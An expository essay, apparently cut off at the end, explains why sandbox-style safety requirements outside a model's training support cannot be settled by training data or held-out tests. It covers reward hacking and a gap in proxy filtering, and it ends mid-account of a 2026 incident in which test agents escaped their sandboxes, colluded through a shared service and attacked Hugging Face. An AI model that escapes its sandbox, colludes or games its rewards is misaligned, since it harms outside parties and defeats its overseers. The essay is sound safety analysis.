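# Why safety properties defined outside a learner's training distribution resist being learned or verified from data

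## Training data, its support, and safety properties

A machine-learning model is a program that developers fit to examples instead of writing by hand. They choose a mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers so that the program's outputs match the examples. Developers can measure fairly directly how the program behaves on inputs like its examples, but those measurements don't establish how it behaves on other inputs. Some safety requirements are mostly about those other inputs.

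Take an AI agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools as well as answering in text, and suppose its developer sets it two requirements:

- Fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers to ordinary users are abusive.
- The agent never leaves its sandbox.

The developer can check the abuse requirement by reading the answers to a random sample of ordinary users' messages and counting violations. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, 3,000 independent answers would all be clean less than 5% of the time, so 3,000 clean answers are decent evidence that the rate is lower. The sandbox requirement is much harder to support. One escape refutes it, but a month of logs with no escapes covers only the situations that arose that month. Because the requirement is "never", it also applies to situations that did not arise, such as a misconfigured proxy or a password left in a file.

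The *Sandbox* entry in the security glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a sandbox as "a restricted, controlled execution environment" that prevents software from accessing system resources it is not authorized to use. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation describes one for its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, commands the agent runs in the sandbox can write only inside the current working directory and connect only to approved internet domains. The operating system and a proxy server outside the sandbox enforce these limits, so they do not rely on the model's good behaviour. However, the proxy filters connections by the hostname a program supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic, and Anthropic warns that code inside the sandbox could use this to reach unapproved hosts. The agent may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox if the user agrees.

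"Leaving the sandbox" has to mean something like the agent accessing a resource without authorization. Whether that happens depends on the sandbox's restrictions as well as on the model, so it helps to hold those restrictions fixed, including any gaps in them, and ask what the model would do under them.

### Learning from a distribution

We can introduce the statistical terms with a made-up agent that faces three kinds of situations. In each, it either acts immediately or asks its user first.

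| Situation | Probability in the training source | What acting at once means |
|---|---|---|
| A request to edit a file | 0.8 | The agent edits the file |
| A request to run the tests | 0.2 | The agent runs the tests |
| A working password for an outside server turns up in a file | 0 | The agent logs in to the server and so leaves the sandbox |

The developer trains the learner on records of what careful engineers did. These training examples come from a probability distribution called the *data distribution*, written $q$. Its *support* is the set of inputs it can produce, ignoring sets of probability zero. Here the support consists of edit requests and test requests, so it doesn't include the password situation.

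Probability zero is a stronger condition than absence from the training set. A situation with probability one in a billion is in the support, so a theorem about situations outside the support does not cover it, even though a million training examples would include it only about one time in a thousand. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because nobody can write down $q$ for a model trained on a large part of the internet. Developers can only argue about what the source of the data might have produced, even if they can list everything in the training set.

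The adjustable numbers are the model's *parameters*, written $w$. The toy agent has three, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, which are the probabilities that it asks first in each of the three situations. A real network can have trillions, and the same parameters shape its behaviour across many inputs, so training on edit requests can change what the network does with a password. The toy agent leaves out this effect because it has a separate parameter for each situation.

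Suppose that in ten records of edit requests, the engineer asked first in one and acted immediately in nine. An agent with $w_1 = 0.1$ gives that sequence a probability of $0.1 \times 0.9^9$, or about 0.039. An agent with $w_1 = 0.5$ gives it about 0.001. This probability, taken as a function of the parameters, is the *likelihood*. The *loss* is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, averaged over the examples: 0.325 for the first agent and 0.693 for the second. Training searches for parameters with low loss.

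The loss on ten records depends partly on luck, so theorists also work with the average loss over the whole data distribution. Sumio Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, splits that average in two. One part is the loss of a best-fitting parameter setting $w_0$, which no other setting can beat. The other is the *average loss gap*, the extra loss that comes from using $w$ instead:

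$$K(w) = \int q(x)\,\log\frac{p(x\mid w_0)}{p(x\mid w)}\,dx$$

Here $x$ is a whole training example, consisting of a situation and its response, and $p(x\mid w)$ is the probability that the model gives it. If engineers in general ask first on 10% of edit requests, an agent with $w_1 = 0.5$ has an average excess loss of 0.368 per edit request. Edit requests make up 80% of the distribution, so the gap is about 0.29 if $w_2$ is set correctly. The password situation has zero weight in the average, so the value of $w_3$ does not affect the gap.

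More than one agent can therefore have a gap of zero. Sumio Watanabe points out that for a large class of models, including neural networks, the best-fitting parameter setting is generally not unique, since different settings can give the same probabilities. Two parameter settings are *equivalent on the data* when their outputs agree on the support except on a set of probability zero. In the toy case, any two agents with the same $w_1$ and $w_2$ are equivalent on the data.

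Developers commonly check a trained model by *held-out testing*, in which they keep some examples from the same source out of training and measure the loss on them. This catches a model that has fitted chance patterns in its training set. For example, ten records of edit requests will contain no case of asking first about a third of the time. Training on such a set pushes $w_1$ to zero and gives a perfect training loss. The first held-out record in which an engineer asked then reveals the mistake, because the agent assigned that record zero probability.

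Held-out records contain no passwords either. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, makes the general point that when two internal mechanisms agree on the training distribution, a held-out test from that distribution cannot tell them apart. He imagines a tool for proving inequalities that passes its held-out examples because they reuse the normal forms and substitutions of the training examples. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, go further, concluding that standard testing and evaluation cannot give assurances of safety for widely deployed general systems. This seems right for tests that come from the training source. But a developer can also put a password in a file by hand and watch what the agent does, and Levine's point does not apply to that test.

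*Bayesian* learning keeps a weight on every parameter setting instead of picking one. The *prior* is the weighting before any data, and the *posterior* is the weighting afterwards. If a developer starts with equal weight on $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_1 = 0.5$, the ten records above move about 97.5% of the weight to 0.1. For a set $U$ of parameter settings, and with $\ell_n$ for the loss on $n$ examples and $\varphi$ for the prior, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give the posterior weight as proportional to

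$$\int_U e^{-n\,\ell_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

This formula depends only on the loss and the prior, so when two parameter settings have the same loss, their relative posterior probability depends only on the prior. If the toy agent's three parameters are independent under its prior, the posterior for $w_3$ stays equal to its prior no matter how many records are added.

Most developers of large networks never write down a prior. Their choice of architecture and training method implies something like one, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the random starting values of the weights as the nearest analogue. The analogy is limited because ordinary training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step towards lower loss and ends at a single setting that need not be probable under the posterior. Levine treats the relation between gradient descent and Bayesian learning as a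 central open question. A theorem about Bayesian learning is therefore some evidence about trained networks, but far from a proof.

### Training on checked outcomes

Developers also train agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model acts, a scoring rule gives the result a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to increase that reward. In mathematics and programming, the scoring rule is often an automatic check of the outcome. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a model asked for the sum of all primes below 20 receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise, no matter how it arrived there.

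DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a language model on rewards of this kind. Apart from a reward for using the required format, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The company deliberately put no constraint on the reasoning that led to it. For each question the model produced 16 answers, and the training method scored each one by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, and ignoring the format reward, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the update makes the right ones more probable.

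Passing a check is evidence only about what the check tests. Lambert also describes a programming task in which a function must return the nth Fibonacci number, and three tests check that its values at 0, 1 and 10 are 0, 1 and 55. A function that stores those three answers and fails on every other input earns full reward. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bases a training method on the fact that failing a check is reliable evidence that a solution is wrong, while passing shows only that the check found no fault. Checks can also miss how a solution was obtained. If the toy agent's reward depends on whether a program passes its tests, the agent earns as much by logging in to the outside server and copying a working program as by writing one.

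In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions help produce the situations it meets next, so the data distribution shifts as the parameters change. A situation with no chance of occurring early in training may become common later. Once the password situation occurs and logging in earns the reward, training reinforces the violation, and missing support is no longer the problem. An escape by a trained agent could therefore result from missing support or from rewarded violations, and this distinction matters for interpreting the sandbox escapes of 2026.

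### Properties that the data distribution leaves open

A precise "never" requirement has to say where it applies. A *region* is a stated set of inputs over which someone wants to test or prove a safety property. The *violation predicate* $B(w)$ is true if the model with parameters $w$ breaks the requirement anywhere in the region, and false otherwise. If the region for the toy agent is the password situation, then $B(w)$ is true whenever $w_3$ is below 1, because any chance of logging in without asking counts as a violation.

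An *on-support property* of a model is completely determined by the model's behaviour on the support. An *off-support property* can differ between two models that behave identically on the support. The rate of abusive answers is on-support, as long as ordinary users send the kind of message that the data distribution produces. The toy agent's $B(w)$ is off-support because an agent that always asks before using a password and one that never asks can be equivalent on the data.

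A requirement is off-support if the region it covers reaches beyond the support of the training data, however strict or lax the requirement is. "No answer to an ordinary user is ever abusive" is as absolute as the sandbox requirement, but it is on-support, up to sets of probability zero. No finite sample could confirm it, however. "The agent asks first in at least half of all password situations" is lax, but it is off-support. Whether a requirement is off-support therefore depends on the training data as much as on the requirement. A developer can bring password situations into the support by adding them to the training source, each with the response a careful engineer would give. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that most current techniques for aligning models work this way, by shaping the training distribution.

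The explicit framing in terms of the support comes from "The Off-Support Barrier", a short paper that Yoshinori Watanabe published in August 2026. (He is not Sumio Watanabe, who founded *singular learning theory*, the Bayesian theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same outputs.) Yoshinori Watanabe argues that a safety constraint such as "the agent does not escape its sandbox" is off-support, so the model's fit to the data distribution does not determine whether the constraint holds, though it does determine the quantities that govern learning in Sumio Watanabe's theory. He concludes that training on outcomes leads to escapes and to reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended), and that priors and penalties give developers little control over such a constraint. He therefore argues that hard limits belong in the software around the model, but adds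 that formal proof can still establish the constraint for a chosen region.

The paper relies on an earlier observation, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discussed in 2025 under the name *underspecification*: many parameter settings fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. Yoshinori Watanabe adds the claim that one fact about the support explains all the rest. That fact has a short proof, but the conclusions also depend on premises about which situations arise in training, which behavior is rewarded, and how a prior distributes probability. Any of these premises could be false even though the fact is true.

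## Why data cannot settle an off-support property

*The Off-Support Barrier* rests on a fact about two models that respond identically to every input the training source can produce. To state it exactly, we need to separate the input from the response in each training example, so from here on $x$ stands for the input alone and $y$ for the response. The data distribution $q$ produces the inputs, and $p(y\mid x,w)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $w$ gives response $y$ to input $x$.

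Yoshinori Watanabe writes the model as a single distribution $p(\cdot\mid w)$ and does not separate modeling whole examples from modeling responses to inputs, but the argument needs that separation. If two models of whole examples both match the training source perfectly, both assign zero probability outside its support, so they cannot disagree there. They can still disagree about how to respond to an input that never occurs. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, made this point about language models two years earlier. Two models can give every complete text the same probability and still continue a prompt differently if the prompt has probability zero.

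### The definition

Two parameter settings $w$ and $w'$ are equivalent on the data, written $w\sim_q w'$, when

$$p(\cdot\mid x,w)=p(\cdot\mid x,w')\quad\text{for all } x \text{ outside a set of } q\text{-probability zero.}$$

This relation sorts the parameter settings into classes. All toy agents with the same values of $w_1$ and $w_2$ form one class, whatever their $w_3$.

A property $B$ is *measurable* with respect to this equivalence if it is constant on each class, so that $w\sim_q w'$ implies $B(w)=B(w')$. (Measure theory adds a technical condition that is not needed here.) On-support properties are measurable in this sense, but an off-support property takes different values within at least one class.

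Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, uses the same definition. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a source of data as sufficient for some purpose exactly when any two reward functions that produce the same data also give the same answer for that purpose. A lemma in the paper shows that if the data cannot distinguish two reward functions, neither can anything computed from the data. In our case, this means that the training loss, the held-out loss, the average loss gap $K(w)$ and any other statistic computed from behaviour on the support cannot distinguish two equivalent parameter settings.

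### The proof

Proposition 1 of *The Off-Support Barrier* is that a safety predicate depending on off-support behaviour is not measurable in this sense. Yoshinori Watanabe sketches the proof, and the steps are easy to fill in. Let $w_+$ and $w_-$ be equivalent on the data, and suppose $w_+$ violates the safety requirement somewhere in the region while $w_-$ does not.

1. Let $N$ be the set of inputs on which the two models respond differently. Because they are equivalent on the data, $q(N)=0$.
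2. Draw $n$ training inputs from $q$. Each lands in $N$ with probability zero, so the probability that any of them does is at most $n\times 0=0$.
3. The likelihood is the product $\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w)$. With probability one, every factor is the same for $w_+$ as for $w_-$, so the two likelihoods are equal.
4. In the ratio of the two posterior weights the likelihoods cancel, which leaves only the prior $\varphi$:

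$$\frac{\text{posterior weight of } w_+}{\text{posterior weight of } w_-}=\frac{\varphi(w_+)}{\varphi(w_-)}\quad\text{for every } n.$$

More data from the same source never changes this ratio.

The argument also applies to any test that only observes a model's responses to inputs drawn from $q$. Such a test passes $w_+$ and $w_-$ with the same probability $s$, so it wrongly passes the unsafe model with probability $s$ and wrongly fails the safe one with probability $1-s$. The larger of these error rates is at least 50%, which is no better than random guessing, however many inputs the test uses.

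### A network with one free parameter

A very small network shows all of this in numbers. Its hidden units use the *ReLU* function, $\mathrm{relu}(z)=\max(z,0)$, which is zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged:

$$f(x)=a\,\mathrm{relu}(x)+b\,\mathrm{relu}(x-1.5)$$

The training inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the responses come from a network with $a=1$, plus random noise. The network violates the requirement if its output exceeds 5 for any input in $[2,3]$.

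For any $x$ between 0 and 1, the term $\mathrm{relu}(x-1.5)$ is zero, so the output is $ax$ for every value of $b$. More data from this range therefore improve the estimate of $a$ but give no information about $b$. With $a=1$, the outputs are as follows.

| $b$ | Output at $x=1$ | Output at $x=2$ | Output at $x=3$ | Violation in $[2,3]$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | No |
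| 4/3 | 1 | 2.67 | 5 | No, exactly at the limit |
| 10 | 1 | 7 | 18 | Yes |

When $b$ is positive, the output rises with $x$, so its largest value in the region is $3+1.5b$, at $x=3$. This exceeds 5 exactly when $b>4/3$. When $b$ is zero or negative, the output in the region never exceeds 3. So $B$ is true exactly when $b>4/3$.

Suppose the developer's prior for $b$ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independent of $a$. The probability of a violation is then about 9% before training and stays there however many examples the developer collects. With a standard deviation of 10, it stays at about 45%. Gradient descent does not help either. The loss does not change when $b$ changes, so plain gradient descent leaves $b$ at its random starting value.

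Data can still change the probability of an off-support violation. Suppose the prior puts half its weight on the network with $a=1$ and $b=0$, and half on the network with $a=2$ and $b=10$. Data on $[0,1]$ will soon rule out $a=2$, and the probability of a violation falls from 50% to nearly zero. Proposition 1 still holds because the two networks are not equivalent on the data. They belong to different classes, and the prior gives weight to only one network in each. Data can shift weight between classes, but the prior alone determines how weight is divided within a class.

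### Symmetry and off-support freedom

Neural networks have many parameter settings that fit the data equally well, and most of the familiar examples are harmless. Suppose we write $a$ as a product $u\cdot v$. Then $u=1,\ v=1$ and $u=2,\ v=0.5$ give the same output for every input, including those in $[2,3]$. A parameter change that leaves the whole function unchanged is called a *symmetry*. Symmetries cannot make a safe network unsafe, but changing $b$ can, because it alters the function outside the support.

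Yoshinori Watanabe counts the two kinds of freedom with a formula from linear algebra. Take the table of derivatives (the *Jacobian*) that has one row for each input and one column for each parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the output for that input changes as that parameter changes. The rank of the table is the number of independent directions in parameter space that affect the outputs. Let $d$ be the number of parameters, $J_S$ the Jacobian for inputs in the support, and $J_X$ the Jacobian for all possible inputs. Then

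$$\underbrace{d-\operatorname{rank}J_S}_{\text{unidentified directions}}=\underbrace{(d-\operatorname{rank}J_X)}_{\text{symmetry}}+\underbrace{(\operatorname{rank}J_X-\operatorname{rank}J_S)}_{\text{off-support freedom}}$$

In the small network, the derivative with respect to $a$ is $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ and with respect to $b$ is $\mathrm{relu}(x-1.5)$. The second is zero on the support, so $J_S$ has rank 1, while $J_X$ has rank 2. Writing $a$ as $u\cdot v$ adds a parameter but no new functions.

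| Parameters | $d$ | Rank of $J_S$ | Rank of $J_X$ | Symmetry | Off-support freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a,\ b$ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $u,\ v,\ b$ | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Yoshinori Watanabe uses this split to withdraw his claim that the same redundancy explains both why networks generalize well and why they can be unsafe. Redundancy from symmetry does nothing to make a network unsafe, even though it counts towards the quantities that govern learning.

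The formula has two problems when applied to a safety requirement. First, off-support freedom counts every direction that affects the output for some input, including inputs outside the region the requirement covers. If the region were $[1.1, 1.4]$, the parameter $b$ would have no effect in it, and the data would settle the requirement even though the table still shows one free direction. It makes more sense to replace $J_X$ with the Jacobian for the support and the region together. Second, even with this change, a free direction only means that the output in the region can change, and the change may be too small to cross the limit.

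The other problem is that derivatives describe only very small changes. Suppose we write $b$ as $s^2$. The derivative of the network's output with respect to $s$ is $2s\,\mathrm{relu}(x-1.5)$, which is zero for every input when $s=0$. At that point the formula gives one direction of symmetry and no off-support freedom. But raising $s$ to 3.2 makes $b$ about 10 and produces a violation, without changing any output on the support. The formula is reliable only where the ranks stay constant nearby, and singular learning theory was built for models in which they often do not. In *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) proved that the rank varies across the parameters of a ReLU network. They also found functions whose parameter settings form several disconnected pieces, and a derivative taken in one piece gives no information about the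 others.

For larger ReLU networks, mathematicians now know how small the symmetry term can be. Multiplying all the weights into a hidden unit by a positive number and dividing all the weights out of it by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so each hidden unit contributes one direction of symmetry. Reordering the units also leaves the function unchanged, but it is a discrete change and adds no direction. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that when the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, the highest rank any parameter setting reaches is exactly the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. The paper also finds networks with further redundancy even though no unit can be removed, so the number of hidden units is only a lower bound on the symmetry term. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*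 (Gegenfurtner, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for deciding whether two parameter settings compute the same function everywhere, but only for certain networks with two hidden layers.

Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, measured both ranks on networks trained to classify MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They estimated the rank over all inputs by feeding in random noise, and compared it with the rank on real digits. After training, the rank on noise was nearly always at or close to the theoretical maximum. The rank on digits was lower, and the gap grew with the size of the network. They concluded that digit images alone do not identify the parameters of these networks, and that inputs from outside the data distribution are needed. Some of the gap arises because the corner pixels are black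 in every digit, so the weights attached to them never affect the output on digits. Those weights would matter only for images with bright corners, so off-support freedom can be large and still irrelevant to a given requirement.

One of their networks also shows the trouble with derivatives. It had 25,720 parameters and 90 hidden units, so its maximum rank was 25,630. The rank on noise started at that maximum and fell to 24,769 during training, leaving 951 directions with no measurable first-order effect even on noise. The 90 scaling symmetries account for fewer than a tenth of these directions, but the formula, read literally, would treat all 951 as harmless.

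### When an unsafe twin exists

Proposition 1 needs a pair of equivalent models, one safe and one unsafe. Yoshinori Watanabe asserts that such a pair exists whenever $B$ depends on behaviour on off-support inputs, but he does not construct one. The small ReLU network supplies a pair, with $b=0$ and $b=10$, but some other families of models do not. If the family contains only straight lines $f(x)=ax$, data on $[0,1]$ determine $a$, and so determine the output at $x=3$, which is $3a$. The data therefore settle a requirement on inputs far outside the support, because the family contains no unsafe model equivalent to a safe one. The condition in the proposition is too weak as stated, and has to include the assumption that the model family contains both members of the pair.

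Many networks use smooth activation functions such as tanh instead of ReLU, so they compute *analytic* functions, which can be described by a power series around every point. Two analytic functions that agree on any interval agree everywhere. If the training inputs cover an interval, or a solid region in higher dimensions, two such networks that match exactly on those inputs are the same function, so no unsafe twin exists.

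This objection refutes the exact statement for those networks, but the practical problem is almost unchanged. Suppose we replace $\mathrm{relu}(x-1.5)$ in the small network with the smooth function $\tfrac{1}{20}\log(1+e^{20(x-1.5)})$, which is almost the same but never exactly zero. The data now carry information about $b$, but between 0 and 1 the networks with $b=0$ and $b=10$ differ by at most 0.000023, while at $x=2$ one gives 2 and the other 7. If the noise in the responses has a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes about 1.6 billion examples for the expected log-likelihood difference between the two networks to reach 1, which is still weak evidence.

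Reizinger and colleagues call this weaker condition *ε-non-identifiability*. It holds when a model has some property but another model within a small distance ε of it, measured by average fit, lacks that property. They proved a case for *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They started from a model with that ability and swapped the ranking of its two most likely answers, but only on long sequences laid out as a prompt of examples. The altered model gives the wrong answer on every such prompt, yet the loss barely changes because the probability of these sequences shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. The result matters for language models that give every text some probability, because exact equivalence is unavailable for them.

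Experimental evidence also suggests that near-twins exist among real networks. Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. They then gave the models prompts such as "abaa", which cannot begin any such string, and checked whether the completed string still had equal numbers of a's and b's. After ordinary training, the models did this 44% of the time on average, and individual runs ranged from 34% to 63%. The researchers also trained models with an added penalty that taught them either to break or to keep the equal-count rule on these impossible prompts.

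| Training | Validation loss | Equal numbers after an impossible prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 44% |
| Taught to break the rule | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Taught to keep the rule | 0.0199 | 83% |

The taught models show that one architecture can represent both behaviours at almost the same loss. They do not show that ordinary training would ever find these extremes, because the researchers used off-support examples to produce them. The spread among the ordinary runs is better evidence of what ordinary training finds, though it is much narrower.

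Models can diverge outside their training distribution even when nobody trains them to. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted the same speech recognition model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, changing only the random seed. The six error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out audiobooks, but differed by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. The run with the best score on audiobooks had the worst score on Common Voice. Harder recordings might produce more spread, so the researchers also compared the runs on difficult audiobooks. Relative to the average error, the spread was 1.1% on easy audiobooks, 4.7% on difficult ones and 18.6% on Common Voice, so difficulty explains only part of the spread on Common Voice.

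The experiment shows that chance in training can produce models that look interchangeable on held-out data but differ substantially elsewhere. However, error rates on unfamiliar recordings are not a safety requirement, and volunteers' recordings may not have probability zero under the audiobook source. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, produced such differences on purpose by training several image models together and penalizing them for relying on the same features. For example, an image model may recognize a bird by its shape or by the trees behind it. Both methods work when the bird is photographed among trees, but the second fails when it is photographed in a street. They concluded that developers need assumptions beyond in-domain scores to choose the model that will do best elsewhere.

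The remaining premise is that $B$ depends on off-support inputs. If the requirement covered only the region $[0,1]$, the value of $a$ would determine whether the small network violates it. When the region extends beyond the support, data from the support can still prove that a model violates the requirement, but they cannot prove that it complies if the family contains unsafe twins. For example, suppose the region is $[0,3]$ and the data show that $a=6$. The output at $x=1$ is then 6, which exceeds the limit, so every network in that class is unsafe whatever its value of $b$.

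### The fair comparison is with the loss gap

Yoshinori Watanabe contrasts $B$ with the learning coefficient, which measures how much parameter volume lies near a best-fitting solution in singular learning theory. He points out that the model family and the data distribution determine the learning coefficient but not $B$. However, the global learning coefficient is a single number for the whole learning problem, whereas $B(w)$ has a value for each parameter setting.

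The contrast therefore also excludes properties that data can settle. In the small network, data on $[0,1]$ completely settle whether $a$ is greater than 0.5. Yet the model family and the data distribution do not determine whether this condition is true until someone picks a parameter setting, so by this standard it would be missing from the learning problem, just as $B$ is.

The average loss gap $K(w)$ makes a better comparison, because it also takes a value for each parameter setting. If the training inputs are spread evenly over $[0,1]$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the gap for the small network is

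$$K(a,b)=\frac{(a-1)^2}{6\sigma^2}$$

This does not contain $b$, so $K$ is constant on each class of equivalent parameters. $B$ is not constant on the class with $a=1$, and Proposition 1 depends only on this difference. Yoshinori Watanabe mentions in his sketch that $K(w)$ depends only on the model and the data distribution, so the correction changes the main claim but not the proof.

One can also ask whether *any* best-fitting network violates the requirement. Given the region and the limit, the model family and the data distribution determine the answer. For the small network, some best fits violate the requirement if $b$ can take any value, but none do if the architecture keeps $b$ between −1 and 1. A developer can therefore sometimes establish that a perfect fit guarantees safety, but only by restricting the model family.

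### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave an older form of this argument in the mid-twentieth century. He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain time $t$, or if it is blue and not observed before $t$. Every green emerald examined before $t is therefore also grue, so the observations made before $t$ fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses disagree about emeralds first examined after $t$. In the terms used here, emeralds examined before $t$ are the support, and the two hypotheses are equivalent on the data.

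Goodman argued that the simplicity of a hypothesis depends on the words one starts with, so we can't reject "grue" just because its definition contains a date and "green" seems simpler. Suppose "bleen" means blue if observed before $t$ and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if observed before $t$ and bleen otherwise, so to them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition.

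The small network has the same feature. The safe setting $b=0$ looks simpler than $b=10$ because it switches off the second term. But a developer could write the same family of functions with a parameter $c=b-10$:

$$f(x)=a\,\mathrm{relu}(x)+(c+10)\,\mathrm{relu}(x-1.5)$$

Now the setting with $c=0$ is the unsafe one. A prior centred on zero, or a training method that pulls unused parameters towards zero, would favour safety in the original version and a violation in this one, even though the data and the available functions are the same in both. Few developers would choose the second version, and preferences like theirs may work well in practice, but they are an assumption that the developer adds to the data.

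The developer is nevertheless in a better position than Goodman's observer, who has to wait until $t$ to see which hypothesis was right. The small network already exists, so its developer can run it on $x=3$ today and see whether the output is 3 or 18.

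## The sandbox escapes of 2026: unseen, rare or rewarded in training?

The small network breaks its limit because its training data never covered the inputs where it goes wrong. Trained agents can also break a rule in situations they met many times in training. This distinction matters for the sandbox escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026. Yoshinori Watanabe uses OpenAI's case to motivate Proposition 1, but the proposition covers only situations with probability zero in training.

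### Four ways training can leave a violation in place

Suppose the toy agent, after training, logs in to the outside server whenever it finds the password. Training could have failed to prevent this in four ways.

| Type of violation | What happened in training | Would more training of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen | No password ever turned up | No |
| Rare | A password turned up once in a billion situations | Yes, but only after billions of situations |
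| Unpunished | Passwords turned up often, and logging in cost the agent no reward | No, and it does harm if logging in helps the agent pass |
| Unrecognized | Passwords turned up often, but the developer's records did not show whether the user had approved a login | No, until the developer finds a way to tell |

Only the unseen violation meets the conditions of Proposition 1. If passwords are rare, the developer can distinguish a safe agent from an unsafe one with a large enough sample. If logging in goes unpunished, the developer has plenty of relevant data and can change the scoring rule. A new scoring rule does not help with unrecognized violations, because it can use only what the developer can observe.

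Yoshinori Watanabe conflates violations that never occur in training with violations that occur but go unpenalised when he describes reward hacking as a constraint that is "off the reward's support". Support refers to which inputs occur, and a violation can occur every day without lowering the reward. A reward with no penalty for violations doesn't distinguish a safe agent from an unsafe one if both succeed equally often, much like the likelihood in Proposition 1. But once violations raise the chance of success, the unsafe agent earns more reward on average.

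The effect is strongest on tasks with no legitimate solution, where only a violation can earn the reward. The scoring method DeepSeek-AI used for DeepSeek-R1 compares 16 attempts at the same task. If 15 stay within the rules and fail, and one breaks out of the sandbox and succeeds, the successful attempt scores about +3.9. If the task is solvable and 8 of the 16 attempts succeed, one of them by breaking out, all eight score +1. Training therefore reinforces breaking out almost four times as strongly on the impossible task, which has no legitimate success to reinforce instead.

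### Does any text have probability zero?

The idea of an unseen situation is hard to apply to language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in principle it gives every possible next token a probability above zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so every finite text also has a probability above zero under the model. Text on the internet has no clear boundary either, and nobody can point to a paragraph that no one could have written. If the data distribution gives every text a probability above zero, then two models that are equivalent on the data must respond identically to every text. A safe model then cannot have an unsafe twin, so Proposition 1 does not apply.

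Part of this objection confuses the model with the source of its data, because the probabilities a model assigns do not determine what the source can produce. In reinforcement learning, however, the model produces some of its own data, so any command it could type has some chance of appearing in training. The reply can still have probability zero, as when a training machine has no network connection and no command can get a response from an outside server.

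For text from the internet the objection seems right, and "absent" usually has to mean "too rare to matter for this sample". We can calculate how rare that is. Suppose a safe model and an unsafe one differ only on inputs with total probability $p$, and a test observes responses to $n$ independent inputs. With probability $(1-p)^n$, none of the inputs lands where the models differ, and the test then sees the same behaviour from both. Its chances of passing the two models can therefore differ by at most $1-(1-p)^n$, and the larger of its two error rates is at least

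$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^n.$$

When $p=0$, this is the 50% that follows from Proposition 1. For a test with a million inputs, the bound falls as follows.

| Probability $p$ of an input where the models differ | Expected number in a million inputs | Larger error rate is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 49.95% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 45% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 18% |
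| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.002% |

The change happens around $p=1/n$. When $p$ is far below that, the situation probably won't appear among the $n$ training examples, so it might as well be unseen. Similarly, a training sample that happens to contain none of the inputs where two models differ can't be used to tell them apart.

The objection therefore weakens the off-support argument, which now shows only that a particular amount of data is unlikely to settle a requirement, not that data can never settle it. Applying the argument also requires an estimate of $p$, which is hard to make for a situation that has not yet occurred. The calculation assumes that $p$ stays fixed, but it may change in reinforcement learning.

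### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a test program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data called the flag. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran them in sandboxes without the safeguards it uses in its products. Agents escaped the sandboxes and, between July 11 and 13, broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

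OpenAI gave outside investigators access to the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 used a shared software service as a message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

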